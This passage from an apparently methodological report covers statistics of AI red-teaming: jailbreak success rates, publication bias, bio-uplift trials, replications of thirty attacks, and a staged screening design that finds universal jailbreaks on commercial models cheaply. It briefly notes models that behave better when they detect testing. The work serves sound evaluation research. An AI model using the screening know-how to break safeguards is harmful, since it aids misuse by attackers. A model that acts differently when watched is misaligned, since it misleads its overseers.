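Correlation between requests can greatly raise the chance that no attack succeeds. Suppose the requests come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, one of the combinations Kaur uses as an example. A model with a 1% true rate has a 4.9% chance of no successes in 300 requests if the requests are independent, and a 23% chance if the families' rates follow a beta distribution. The number of requests needed for a tenfold shift roughly doubles, from 458 to about 930. Kaur's simpler correction multiplies the sample by 3.4, giving about 1,560, but Kaur describes it as an approximation and prefers the beta-binomial model.

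In the running example, if the twenty requests were four rewordings each of five originals, and rewordings of the same original always gave the same result, the test would amount to 0 successes out of 5. The upper bound would then be 45% instead of 14%. An adaptive campaign counts as a single trial, so one failed campaign is 0 successes out of 1, and the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%.

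Dependence can also come from the model. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better, this affects every request at once, so a larger sample doesn't help. Kaur notes that the positive control would then make the procedure look more discriminating than it is. Adaptive attacks could help the tester by finding rare failures with far fewer requests than random sampling needs. Kaur leaves open how much they help when harm is rare, and says a good enough result would change the limits.

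Even a valid bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, since the queries came from ordinary use.

### Trials of whether AI helps people do harm

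Some dangers depend on what a person can do with a model's help. Researchers measure that help with human uplift trials, which typically compare people who have an AI model and the internet with people who have only the internet. Developers and governments often look to these trials for reassurance, so it matters how they interpret a null result.

The best-known early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university biology course, and gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4. Participants answered written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

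OpenAI found no statistically significant differences after a Bonferroni correction. It had tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, so the significance threshold would have been 0.001 if it counted all 50 comparisons. OpenAI noted in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, with no correction, would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction is meant for searches through many unrelated outcomes, while this study had one obvious question: whether the model makes people more accurate. He was right that the overall test fits that question better, though it keeps its 5% error rate only if OpenAI chose it before seeing the data. Two of his other points are weaker. He noted that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's level of concern, against 1 of 25 without it, but Fisher's test gives a two-sided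 p-value of 0.35. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the tasks were independent. They were not, because the same people did all five.

The correction matters less than the conclusion that OpenAI drew. Its summary said GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", which sets an upper limit that a non-significant test can't establish. OpenAI conceded that the study could detect only very large effects. It also argued that in a test meant as an early warning, a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm, whereas standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) drew on the dispute to ask whether statistical significance is enough to judge such experiments.

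The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an even smaller trial by Anthropic, with groups of 8 to 10 people. If a trial had ten people per group, a yes-or-no outcome and no successes in the control group, at least five people in the AI group would have to succeed for a significant two-sided result.

The largest randomized trial of hands-on laboratory work is much more informative, but its main result is still hard to interpret. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24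 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. They also fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks, which pools the tasks much as the team pooled its attacks. For a typical task, it estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. This is probably the best summary of the trial, although the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished. Neither interval excludes a doubling, which regulators might have decided beforehand would matter.

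One of the trial's senior researchers wrote, in a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the result was informative mainly because it surprised most experts and established how well novices do without AI. The researcher cautioned that such trials may understate what models can do in the real world, since many participants are slow to learn how to use them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the result. The forecasters also saw one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the convergence.

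A later reanalysis suggests that the models' mistakes explain part of the null result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' notebooks and transcripts for one task that began with choosing DNA fragments, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right fragments, but only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task, compared with 21% of the original 56. People who got the first step right were probably more capable to begin with, so 41% may overestimate how many of the others would have finished if they had also got it right. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled participants. The trial tested people using models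 from mid-2025, so a developer can't use its result to show that a current model is safe.

The evidence of uplift on written and computer-based work is already clear. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study wasn't fully randomized, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions. It had only 57 participants, but a small study can be decisive when the effect is this large.

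*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. In a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', this threshold would make a real uplift even easier to miss. Before a trial starts, researchers who want it to serve as a warning should choose the smallest uplift that would worry them. They should treat the result as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that uplift.

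## Correcting for attack results that were never published

The team can correct Attack A's 30% from its own records, because it knows how many attacks it tried and how they scored. A reader of the published paper usually knows neither, and can't see the studies that other teams never wrote up. The reader has to guess how results are selected for publication, or estimate it from the rest of the literature.

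### How a literature of positive results forms

*Reproducibility* (2025), an article on AI governance, lists the usual reasons why negative results go unpublished: reviewers reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, few people cite them, and funders favour positive ones. Attack research probably has another cause. A researcher whose attack scores 15% will often revise it until it scores 80%, then describe only the final version. This is ordinary engineering, but it means that low success rates go unreported.

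The best measurements of selective publication come from other fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate that about two thirds of the null results from one set of US government-funded experiments were never written up. In psychology, 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of hypotheses people choose to register rather than from selective publication.

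A closer comparison is *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), in which McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that apply machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. According to Lee, 93% of the articles claimed to beat standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline. A red-team study would have the same flaw if it gave an attack fifty attempts per request and compared it with plain requests that got one. McGreivy and Hakim also found statistical evidence that negative results were missing. Machine learning has a few outlets for such results. *Position* (2024), an essay in favour of publishing them, cites a NeurIPS workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!".

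Developers, by contrast, would rather report a low success rate when they test their own models, and they can choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge. How much this lowers the published figures is unknown.

Some results stay private because publishing them could help attackers. A tester who breaks a widely used model, for example, may tell only its developer. Even republishing known attacks carries some risk. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns attack papers into working code, and warns that it could make misuse easier. Because the strongest results tend to be kept secret and the weakest tend never to be written up, we can't assume that published success rates are too high across the board. The rate reported for an individual attack in an academic paper, though, is probably too high.

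### Correcting one published result

Suppose that a result appears in print only if at least 5 of 20 requests succeeded. The chance that a reader sees a score of *k* is then the ordinary binomial chance divided by the chance that the study appears at all:

P(k, given publication) = C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k) / P(5 or more successes at rate p)

Statisticians call this a conditional likelihood. The conditional maximum likelihood estimate is the value of *p*, the true rate, that makes this likelihood largest. The calculation for A's 6 successes is as follows.

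| True rate | Chance of exactly 6 out of 20 | Chance of 5 or more | Chance of 6, given publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 20.5% |
| 15% | 4.5% | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| 20% | 10.9% | 37.0% | 29.5% |
| 21.5% | 12.9% | 43.6% | 29.6% |
| 25% | 16.9% | 58.5% | 28.8% |
| 30% | 19.2% | 76.2% | 25.1% |

The second column is highest at a true rate of 30%, which is the observed rate, and the last column is highest at about 21.5%. Between true rates of 15% and 30%, the ordinary chance of scoring 6 more than quadruples, but the conditional chance stays between 25% and 30%. A reader who knows that low scores are never published therefore learns little about the true rate from a score of 6, which is why the conditional interval for A ran from 1% to 54%.

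A published score of 5 gives an estimate of 0% for the attack's true success rate. An attack that almost never works will occasionally pass by luck, and when it does, it nearly always scores exactly 5. The chance of a 5, given that the attack passed, therefore keeps rising as the true rate falls toward zero. A true rate of 0% is implausible, since plain requests succeed 10% of the time, so the estimate shows only that the paper contains no good evidence that the attack beats plain asking.

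The conditional estimate is zero for a score of 5, but 21.5% for a score of 6, about 31% for 7 and about 39% for 8. For an attack like A, with a true rate of 20%, 47% of the published studies would have a score of 5 and so an estimate of zero. Over all the published studies, the conditional estimate averages about 14%, which is about 6 percentage points too low, while the raw rate averages 29%, about 9 points too high.

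The correction changes the estimate less when there is more data. If a paper reports 60 successes out of 200, and the threshold for publication was the 28 successes needed for significance at 0.05, an attack with a true rate of 30% would almost always reach it, so the corrected estimate stays at 30%. Attack B's estimate also stays at 90%, even with only twenty requests.

The corrected estimate depends on the assumed rule for which results go unpublished. If the strong results were kept secret instead, so that no score of 15 or more appeared, the same formula would turn a published 14 out of 20 into an estimate of 100%. Shrinkage toward a sound prior is more stable and, as the section on wrong shrinkage explained, needs no extra correction when each attack has its own true rate. But a reader who has only published results can't fit that prior without first correcting them for selective publication.

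### Estimating the publication rule from many studies

Some low scores are published, only less often than high ones, so a strict cut-off doesn't describe real publication. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) models this with a function that gives the probability of publication for each possible result. Selective publication multiplies the chance of each result by its publication probability, then divides by the average publication probability for a study with that true effect. Only the ratios between publication probabilities matter, because halving all of them would leave the mix of published results unchanged.

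For A, let β be the probability that a score below 5 is published, divided by the probability that a score of 5 or more is published. The denominator of the conditional likelihood becomes P(5 or more) + β × P(4 or fewer). The estimates change as follows.

| Value of β | Estimate for 5 out of 20 | Estimate for 6 out of 20 (A) | Estimate for 18 out of 20 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (low scores never appear) | 0% | 21.5% | 90% |
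| 0.03 | 14% | 23% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 24% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 27% | 90% |
| 1 (no selection) | 25% | 30% | 90% |

If a low score has even a 3% chance of being published, the correction no longer gives the absurd estimate of zero. A reader who doesn't know which row applies can still report that A's estimate is between 21.5% and 30% under any of these rules.

Andrews and Kasy prefer a median-unbiased estimate to the maximum likelihood one. The median-unbiased estimate is the true value that would make the observed result the median of published results, so it is too high half the time and too low half the time. If low scores are never published, the estimate for A is about 25%, counting half the probability of an exact tie on each side.

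They estimate β from one of two kinds of data, the first of which is replications. Suppose someone repeats many published attacks, each on twenty new requests. If publication didn't depend on the score, a pair that scored 6 and then 3 would be as common as a pair that scored 3 and then 6. Now suppose 20 pairs have a high original and a low repeat, and only 2 have the reverse. Low originals are then about a tenth as likely to be published as high ones, so β is about 0.1. This works only if nobody selects the repeats by their results.

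The second kind of data consists of published studies of different sizes, and requires no replications. If small and large studies examine equally strong effects, their results should have the same centre, with a wider spread among the small studies. If low results are missing from the small studies, we can infer the publication rule from the pattern of missing results.

Both methods gave similar answers in the two fields where Andrews and Kasy could try them.

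| Literature | Data | How often non-significant results appear, relative to significant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 18 studies with replications | 2.9% from replications, 3.8% from the original studies alone |
| Experimental psychology | 73 studies with replications | 0.9% and 1.7%, for results that missed even the 0.10 threshold |

Part of the economics figure arises because the replicators chose to repeat each paper's most important significant finding. In psychology, 62 of the 73 original 95% intervals excluded zero, but only 28 did after the correction. The corrected estimates agreed fairly well with the replication results where the original evidence was weak, and less well where it was strong.

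The method needs many studies. Using 22 estimates of how deworming programmes affect children's weight, Andrews and Kasy estimated that non-significant results were 2.5 times more likely than significant ones to appear in the collection, but the standard error was 1.9, so they drew no firm conclusion. They also advise against raising publication thresholds to match the corrected intervals, because authors would then select results based on the new threshold.

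The second method's main assumption is doubtful for red-team papers. Small studies are often small because each attempt takes a lot of time or money, and an attack that takes an expert several days may well be stronger than one that a script can run ten thousand times. Higher success rates in small studies would then reflect stronger attacks as well as unpublished failures. Researchers who retune an attack until it passes are another problem. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) reports that selection models capture missing studies almost perfectly, but that p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it yields a significant result, is much harder to model.

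### Funnel plots and p-curves

Two simpler methods are more common. A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. Large studies cluster near the average and small ones scatter more widely on both sides, forming a funnel. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of 120 psychology experiments, explains that a lopsided funnel can be a sign of publication bias if there's no other reason for effect and standard error to be linked. Egger's regression test checks for lopsidedness formally.

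Attack success rates can make a funnel plot asymmetric even if no study is missing, because the estimated standard error depends on the success rate. On twenty requests, it is 11 points for an attack that succeeds 50% of the time and 7 points for one that succeeds 90% of the time, so the stronger attack looks more precise. The ostracism researchers had a similar problem and ran a second version of the asymmetry test that used sample size instead of standard error, which would help here too.

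A funnel plot also needs enough studies. *The SNP rs931794 in 15q25.1 Is Associated with Lung Cancer Risk*, a genetics meta-analysis of only five studies, cites the standard advice to test for funnel-plot asymmetry only with ten or more, because with fewer the tests can't tell chance from real asymmetry. *The Effectiveness of Positive Psychology Interventions for Promoting Well-being of Adults* notes that this minimum rises when the studies differ from one another. *The Burden and Genetic Diversity of Mycobacterium bovis Infection in Humans*, which pooled proportions as a red-team meta-analysis does, judged that even a visibly lopsided funnel is inconclusive when studies differ enough.

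The other method, the p-curve, uses only the significant results. If none of the effects is real, significant p-values should be spread evenly, with a fifth of them between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effects are real, most should be close to zero. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, says the p-curve is meant to help rule out selective reporting as the only explanation for a set of significant results. That is a narrower question than how many studies are missing, so *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) leaves p-curve out of its comparison of detection methods.

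P-curve can also estimate the average effect, but *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* shows that p-curve overestimates it when true effects differ moderately or widely between studies. Attacks differ that much, as A and B did even though they came from the same team in the same study.

The p-curve tests are in dispute. Morey and Davis-Stober (2026), in *On the poor statistical properties of the p-curve meta-analytic procedure*, recommend against using them at all, and in a 2025 summary of the paper, Morey mentions that the tests are extremely sensitive to p-values near the cut-off. Simonsohn accepts that p-curve can behave as they describe but doubts that this matters in practice.

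Small red-team studies probably do distort a p-curve, because a test on twenty requests can produce only a few different p-values. Among useless attacks that pass the 0.05 threshold, 74% have exactly 5 successes and a p-value of 0.043, as do 47% of the passing attacks that really work, like A. A p-curve drawn from such studies would show a pile-up just under 0.05, the usual sign of manipulated results, even if every researcher had been honest.

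Both methods also assume that the studies measure the same thing, which attack papers rarely do. Nguyen and colleagues averaged their success rates over eight attacks and three models, and got 68.3% with the keyword check, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with the rubric. Two papers on the same attack could differ by more than 40 points because they scored it differently, even with no selective publication. The number of attempts matters as much. On one model, an attack labelled "rewriting" led DeepInception by 32 points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many responses each could collect and how the rewriting search ran. Chouldechova and colleagues add that even full standardisation would not be enough if the judge's error rates differed between attacks or models.

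### Evidence of bias in red-team papers

There appears to be no meta-analysis of attack papers, and so no estimate of β for this literature. The evidence that published attack success rates are too high is indirect, and much of it concerns how researchers measure success rather than which studies get published.

The closest thing to a survey is GuidedBench, in which Huang and colleagues review 37 jailbreak papers. They report that some attacks had claimed success rates above 90%, while the best of the ten they re-tested reached only about 30%. The two figures aren't comparable, because GuidedBench gives partial credit, so a response that covers two of five scoring points counts as 40% of a success, and its core questions are ones that all the tested models refuse when asked plainly. The drop mostly reflects a stricter definition of success. The 37 papers were also highly cited or from top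 venues, so they are a poor sample for learning about unpublished results.

Monteuuis and colleagues state that published rates are "systematically inflated". They base this on the drop they found when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row for a success, but that stricter standard would lower an attack's rate even without selective reporting. The attacks they compared kept the same ranking, so the published rates are still mostly adequate for identifying the strongest of them.

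The case for selection among settings is stronger. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports that, for one attack family, the best setting scored at least five times the average on all three models and more than seven times the average on one of them. It also discusses an earlier paper on an attack called CodeAttack, whose success rate against Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when one setting was changed. The earlier paper published both figures. A paper that published only the 74% figure would contain no error, and readers could not detect the omission.

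Published attack success rates are therefore likely to be higher than a typical user of the same attack would get. No one has measured how much of the gap comes from unpublished studies rather than from favourable settings and lenient judges.

### Re-running thirty published attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* is the best evidence on the other side. Fang and colleagues used three AI agents to re-implement each of 30 attacks. One planned the code from the paper, one wrote it and one checked it. They also had the original code for 22 of the attacks. They then ran each attack on the dataset and model used in the original paper, with the same judge where practical, and compared its success rate with the published one.

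On average, the new rate was 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one, with differences ranging from −16 to +20 points. Fourteen attacks did worse than published, fourteen did better and two matched exactly. If selection had badly inflated the published rates, most of the new ones should have been lower.

But the comparison was biased toward higher reproduced rates. Whenever an attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, the system ran an extra repair pass and measured it again, keeping the second version if it came at least as close to the published rate or scored higher. Six attacks were repaired this way, and Fang and colleagues report that the average gap among the hardest six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without the repairs, the overall mean gap would have been roughly −1.5 to −1.8 points instead of +0.26. Some of the improvement may have come from real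 debugging, but some was probably luck, because an attack that has just scored unusually low tends to do better on the next run even if nobody changes the code.

Nobody rechecked the attacks that scored above their published rates. Four of them beat those rates by more than 10 points, and together these four raise the mean by about 2 points. The largest gain, 20 points for an attack labelled SATA-MLM, came partly from stronger retries in the new code, so the new version was not the same procedure as the one originally measured.

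Correcting the tilt still leaves a small average difference. If the 30 attacks are treated as independent, the 95% interval extends about 3 points on either side of the published mean difference, and removing the repairs would shift that interval down by about 2 points. Average inflation of 10 points in these settings looks unlikely, but 3 or 4 points is quite possible.

We should also expect a small difference for attacks like these. Of the 30 published rates, 21 were 80% or higher and none was below 41%. Attacks that strong easily pass any significance threshold, as B does, so a threshold would hardly bias their rates. The lack of low rates is suspicious, since somebody must have tried attacks that scored 15%. But researchers may have kept improving their attacks before publishing, or the choice of models could explain it.

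The replication method of Andrews and Kasy would not work on this data. It requires that only the original results be subject to selection, but the repair pass also selected among the repeats. It also requires a new sample, but Fang and colleagues drew on the same public test sets as the original papers. If a paper's requests happened to be easy, a re-run on the same requests would also have an inflated success rate. An overly generous judge would inflate both the original and re-run rates.

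Above all, re-running a chosen setting can't reveal the settings that the authors left out. One bijection-learning configuration scored 81%, although the 36 configurations averaged 16%. A faithful re-run of that configuration would score about 81% again, so the difference between the original and the re-run would be close to zero. Fang and colleagues chose one setting per paper from its main results table, preferring the newest model in OpenAI's GPT family. This avoids deliberately picking the highest number, but the table contains only what the paper's authors decided to show.

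Their second experiment ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same test set and judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that fifteen of the attacks never broke. Most of the attacks are older than that model, so selective reporting can't explain why their original papers omit these failures. But a reader who assumed that a published rate applied to every model would be badly wrong.

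Details missing from the papers also made a large difference. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and the original code. The versions built from the paper alone averaged 66.5%, and those that also used the code averaged 86.3%, while the papers had reported 77.0%. If a team re-implements an attack and gets a rate 10 points lower than published, the winner's curse may have inflated the published rate, or the team may only have guessed a default setting wrong.

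## Confirming a result on new requests and reporting every attempt

Readers who correct a published success rate for selective reporting have to guess which results are missing. A team that still has access to the model can remove the need to guess by retesting its chosen attack on requests it did not use to choose that attack.

### Freezing the attack and running it once

The procedure has four steps:

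1. Before exploring, shuffle the available requests and set some aside.
2. Explore freely on the rest. The team can reword attacks, drop them, change settings and read the responses.
3. Freeze the chosen attack, and write down the model version, the number of attempts per request, the judge, the rule for ambiguous responses, the number of new requests and the test.
4. Run the frozen attack once on the requests set aside, and report the count whatever it is.

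Sample splitting does the same thing with data the team already has, at the price of exploring on fewer requests.

Suppose the team retests Attack A on 100 new requests and 19 succeed. The estimated success rate is 19%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 12.5% to 27.8%. Against a 10% baseline, significance at the 0.05 level requires at least 16 successes, and 19 successes give a p-value of 0.005. The team retested A only because its original score was high, but the new result was not selected for being high, so over many such retests the new rate averages A's true 20%.

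Adding the results from the original 20 requests to those from the 100 new ones would bring back part of the bias. An attack like A averages 5.9 successes out of 20 in the studies where it passes, so the combined rate over 120 requests would average 21.6%. A Bayesian estimate can use all 120 if the prior fits. With a Beta(2, 18) prior and 25 successes, the estimate is 27/140, or 19%.

The guarantee no longer holds if the team publishes only successful retests, though the effect is small with 100 requests, where the retests of A that pass average about 21%. Retrying does more harm. A useless attack passes a single retest 4% of the time, but if the team can revise it and try again on new requests, it passes at least one of three retests 11.5% of the time. A report therefore has to include failed retests.

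### How many new requests

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, use a standard formula to plan confirmation runs. For a baseline *p₀*, a true rate *p₁*, a one-sided 0.05 threshold and 80% power, it is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

This gives 69 requests for 20% against 10%, slightly fewer than the 78 the exact test requires. Confirming a smaller gap takes far more requests.

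| True rate, against a 10% baseline | Requests for 80% power | Successes required |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 6 |
| 20% | 78 | 13 |
| 15% | about 270 | about 36 |
| 12% | about 1,500 | about 170 |

The team should plan with a cautious guess at the true rate, such as A's shrunk estimate of 20%, rather than the 30% it observed. These numbers also apply only if the baseline is known. If the team has to measure the baseline again, it needs roughly 160 attacked requests and 160 plain ones to detect the same gap. Testing the same requests with and without the attack may make the comparison more precise and reduce the number needed.

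Huang and colleagues tested whether *GuidedBench*, the benchmark that gives partial credit for each response, has enough questions. They repeatedly drew samples of 10 to 200 questions and measured the width of the 95% interval for each attack's score. The width fell steeply up to about 100 questions and slowly after that, averaging 6.2 points at 200. They concluded that 200 questions are enough because the gaps between attacks usually exceed 10 points.

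That figure is too optimistic for a team that counts successes. Partial-credit scores usually vary less than yes-or-no results, and intervals averaged over attacks that mostly scored low are narrower still. Any such curve flattens because halving the interval's width takes four times as many requests, so the flattening doesn't show how many requests are enough. For an attack that succeeds on 20% of requests, the Wilson interval and the power against a 10% baseline are as follows.

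| Requests | Width of the 95% interval | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 points | 12% |
| 20 | 34 points | 37% |
| 50 | 22 points | 56% |
| 100 | 16 points | 87% |
| 200 | 11 points | 99% |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends separate sets for exploring, tuning and final evaluation in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). As a rule of thumb, it suggests a handful of items for exploring, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final run, though it notes that the absolute size of a set usually matters more than these percentages. With 120 requests, a 30% share leaves 36 for confirming A, which gives only 43% power. The team in the example instead explored on 20 requests and confirmed on 100.

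### Confirming one attack or three

The highest-scoring attack may not be the best one. In the earlier example of one real attack with a 20% rate among eleven useless ones, the real attack scored highest 41% of the time and finished in the top three 69% of the time. Retesting the top three is more likely to include the real attack than retesting only the top one, but it leaves fewer requests for each attack and requires a stricter significance threshold. With Bonferroni's correction for three tests, the chances of confirming the real attack are as follows.

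| Total requests | Retest the top attack only | Retest the top three |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 36% | 23% |
| 300 | 41% | 50% |

With 100 requests, it is better to test one attack, because splitting them among three leaves 33 requests each and only 33% power. With 300, the extra requests add almost nothing to the test of a single attack, and the main risk is that the team picked the wrong one.

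The running example is easier because Attack B is so strong. Ten new requests are enough to test B, which leaves 90 for A. Under Holm's correction, B almost certainly passes first, and A is then tested at the ordinary 0.05 threshold. A needs at least 15 successes in 90 requests to pass, and the test has 82% power.

### A screen-then-confirm test of commercial models

Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a much larger version of this design in mid-2026. They call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks. They built 1,500 attack variants, 1,000 at random and 500 specified by one experienced red-teamer, and had 72 requests per area. Running every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 responses per model, so they screened the variants in three stages. The last two columns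 show how often a variant would pass each stage at two true success rates.

| Stage | Requests per area | Successes required | Passes if the true rate is 10% | Passes if the true rate is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.5% | 97% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 | under 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 | practically never | 56% |

Screening variants first is a sensible use of a budget because this stage uses a ninth of the responses, eliminates nearly all the weak variants and loses few strong ones. An attacker who screens on eight requests first would spend an estimated $102 to find a universal attack on Grok 4.5 in the chemical area, compared with $719 without screening. Screening on too many requests can raise the cost. The median cost for that model was $122 with three screening requests, $164 with eight and $323 with thirty.

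The random search found 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the red-teamer's variants produced 385 and 231. Neither search found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Selection can't explain gaps that large, but the counts are imprecise. A variant with a true rate of 70% passes the final threshold 21% of the time, and one at exactly 75% fails 44% of the time. By the team's own formula, distinguishing a variant with a true rate of 85% from one at 75% takes 103 requests, and only 72 were available.

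The final 72 requests appear to include the 32 used in the two screens, so the last stage does not confirm the result on new requests alone. The resulting bias is small because the screens were lenient. A variant with a true rate of 60% that passed both would average about 61% on all 72 requests. Scoring only the 40 unused requests would remove the bias.

The judge's errors matter more. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the automatic judge wrongly marked 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those errors fell evenly on all responses, a variant would need a true success rate of about 98% to average 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so a variant that always worked would average 67% and reach the 75% bar only about 8% of the time. This may be part of the reason the random search found no universal biology attacks on any of these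 four models. It can't be the only reason, since the red-teamer's variants had produced ten on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the testing may have missed some attacks.

The judge's error rates also have a small selection problem. Only a fifth of the sample had labels from two people, and a blind second review covered just the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. That review changed 18 labels, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. Reviewing only disagreements can raise agreement but not lower it, because it leaves out cases where the judge and the labeller made the same mistake.

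### When the model or the requests change

Confirming a result assumes that the model hasn't changed between tests. Timm and colleagues tested in two separate weeks, starting on 29 June and 13 July, and by the second week three of the four developers had newer flagship models for them to test. A model can also change while keeping its name. The International Network warns that a provider may alter how it serves a model, for instance by compressing it, in ways that are hard to see in total scores. A team can guard against this by running requests with and without the attack on the same days, in random order. If the new baseline is far from 10%, the team shouldn't compare the attack's new success rate with the old one.

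Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public attacks to work less well, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely. A low retest score may therefore mean that the first score was high by chance or that the developer has since blocked the attack, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Retesting before disclosure makes a patch less likely, but the provider of a commercial service can still see every request.

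Test requests can also leak into training data. Beyer and colleagues show that a model trained to resist attacks looks more robust on the dataset used in its training, or on similar data. They propose fixed, separate sets for training and testing, with new held-out sets at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that will test models on datasets kept out of their training. Scale AI held out the data for its 600-question chemistry benchmark for the same reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

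New requests take expert time. Timm and colleagues had two outside specialists rate each of the 180 technical requests that made up half of their dataset. A team that can't produce 100 good new requests should confirm only its strongest attack, or describe the weaker ones as unconfirmed. Rewording the original twenty requests would not help, because the new versions would share the originals' difficulty.

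### What a log of attempts must contain

Confirming the rate for attack A gives no information about the other eleven attacks. To correct their rates, readers need the team's log, and each correction in this report uses a different part of it.

| What the log records | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Every attack and wording tried, including abandoned ones | Adjusting the threshold for the real number of tests |
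| Successes and requests for each, and whether the run was exploratory or final | Fitting a prior and shrinking the rates |
| The result on each request, with codes for the request and its family | Paired tests, cluster corrections and the bootstrap |
| The rule for dropping, retrying or stopping | Conditional estimates |
| Attempts per request, for the attack and for plain requests | A fair comparison with the baseline |
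| Every verdict, the judge's version and any human labels | Correcting for the judge's errors |
| Dates, model version, provider and settings | Checking whether the model changed |

The Network asks evaluators for much of this, including full model and judge logs, labels for the purpose of each run, and a record of the settings they tried and discarded. Using evaluation software that logs automatically is safer than relying on memory, because testers are unlikely to write down ideas they try in a chat window before the study starts.

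Safety is not a good reason to leave out the failures, because a row reading "Attack 7, 1 success out of 20" gives an attacker almost no information. Timm and colleagues redacted the details of their successful attacks, identified some techniques only by number, and offered the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers on request. A team can also publish a digital fingerprint of the frozen attack file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so that a trusted reviewer can later check that the confirmation run used the frozen attack.

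### What registration can and cannot do

Registering a study means depositing a dated plan before collecting the data. It suits the confirmation run because by then the team knows the attack, the judge, the number of requests and the test. A public registration also leaves a record of the planned study even if the team never publishes the result.

Exploration is harder to register because testers can't list in advance every attack they will think of. A team can still register its budget, the requests it has set aside and the rule for choosing what to confirm, then label everything else as exploratory. Registration can't show that the team didn't run the attack privately beforehand, and it doesn't fix a bad judge or unrepresentative requests. If a team registered after a private trial run, its report would be more convincing but its rate would be just as biased. When the stakes are high, someone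 outside the team therefore needs to hold the requests set aside.

### What current guidance asks for

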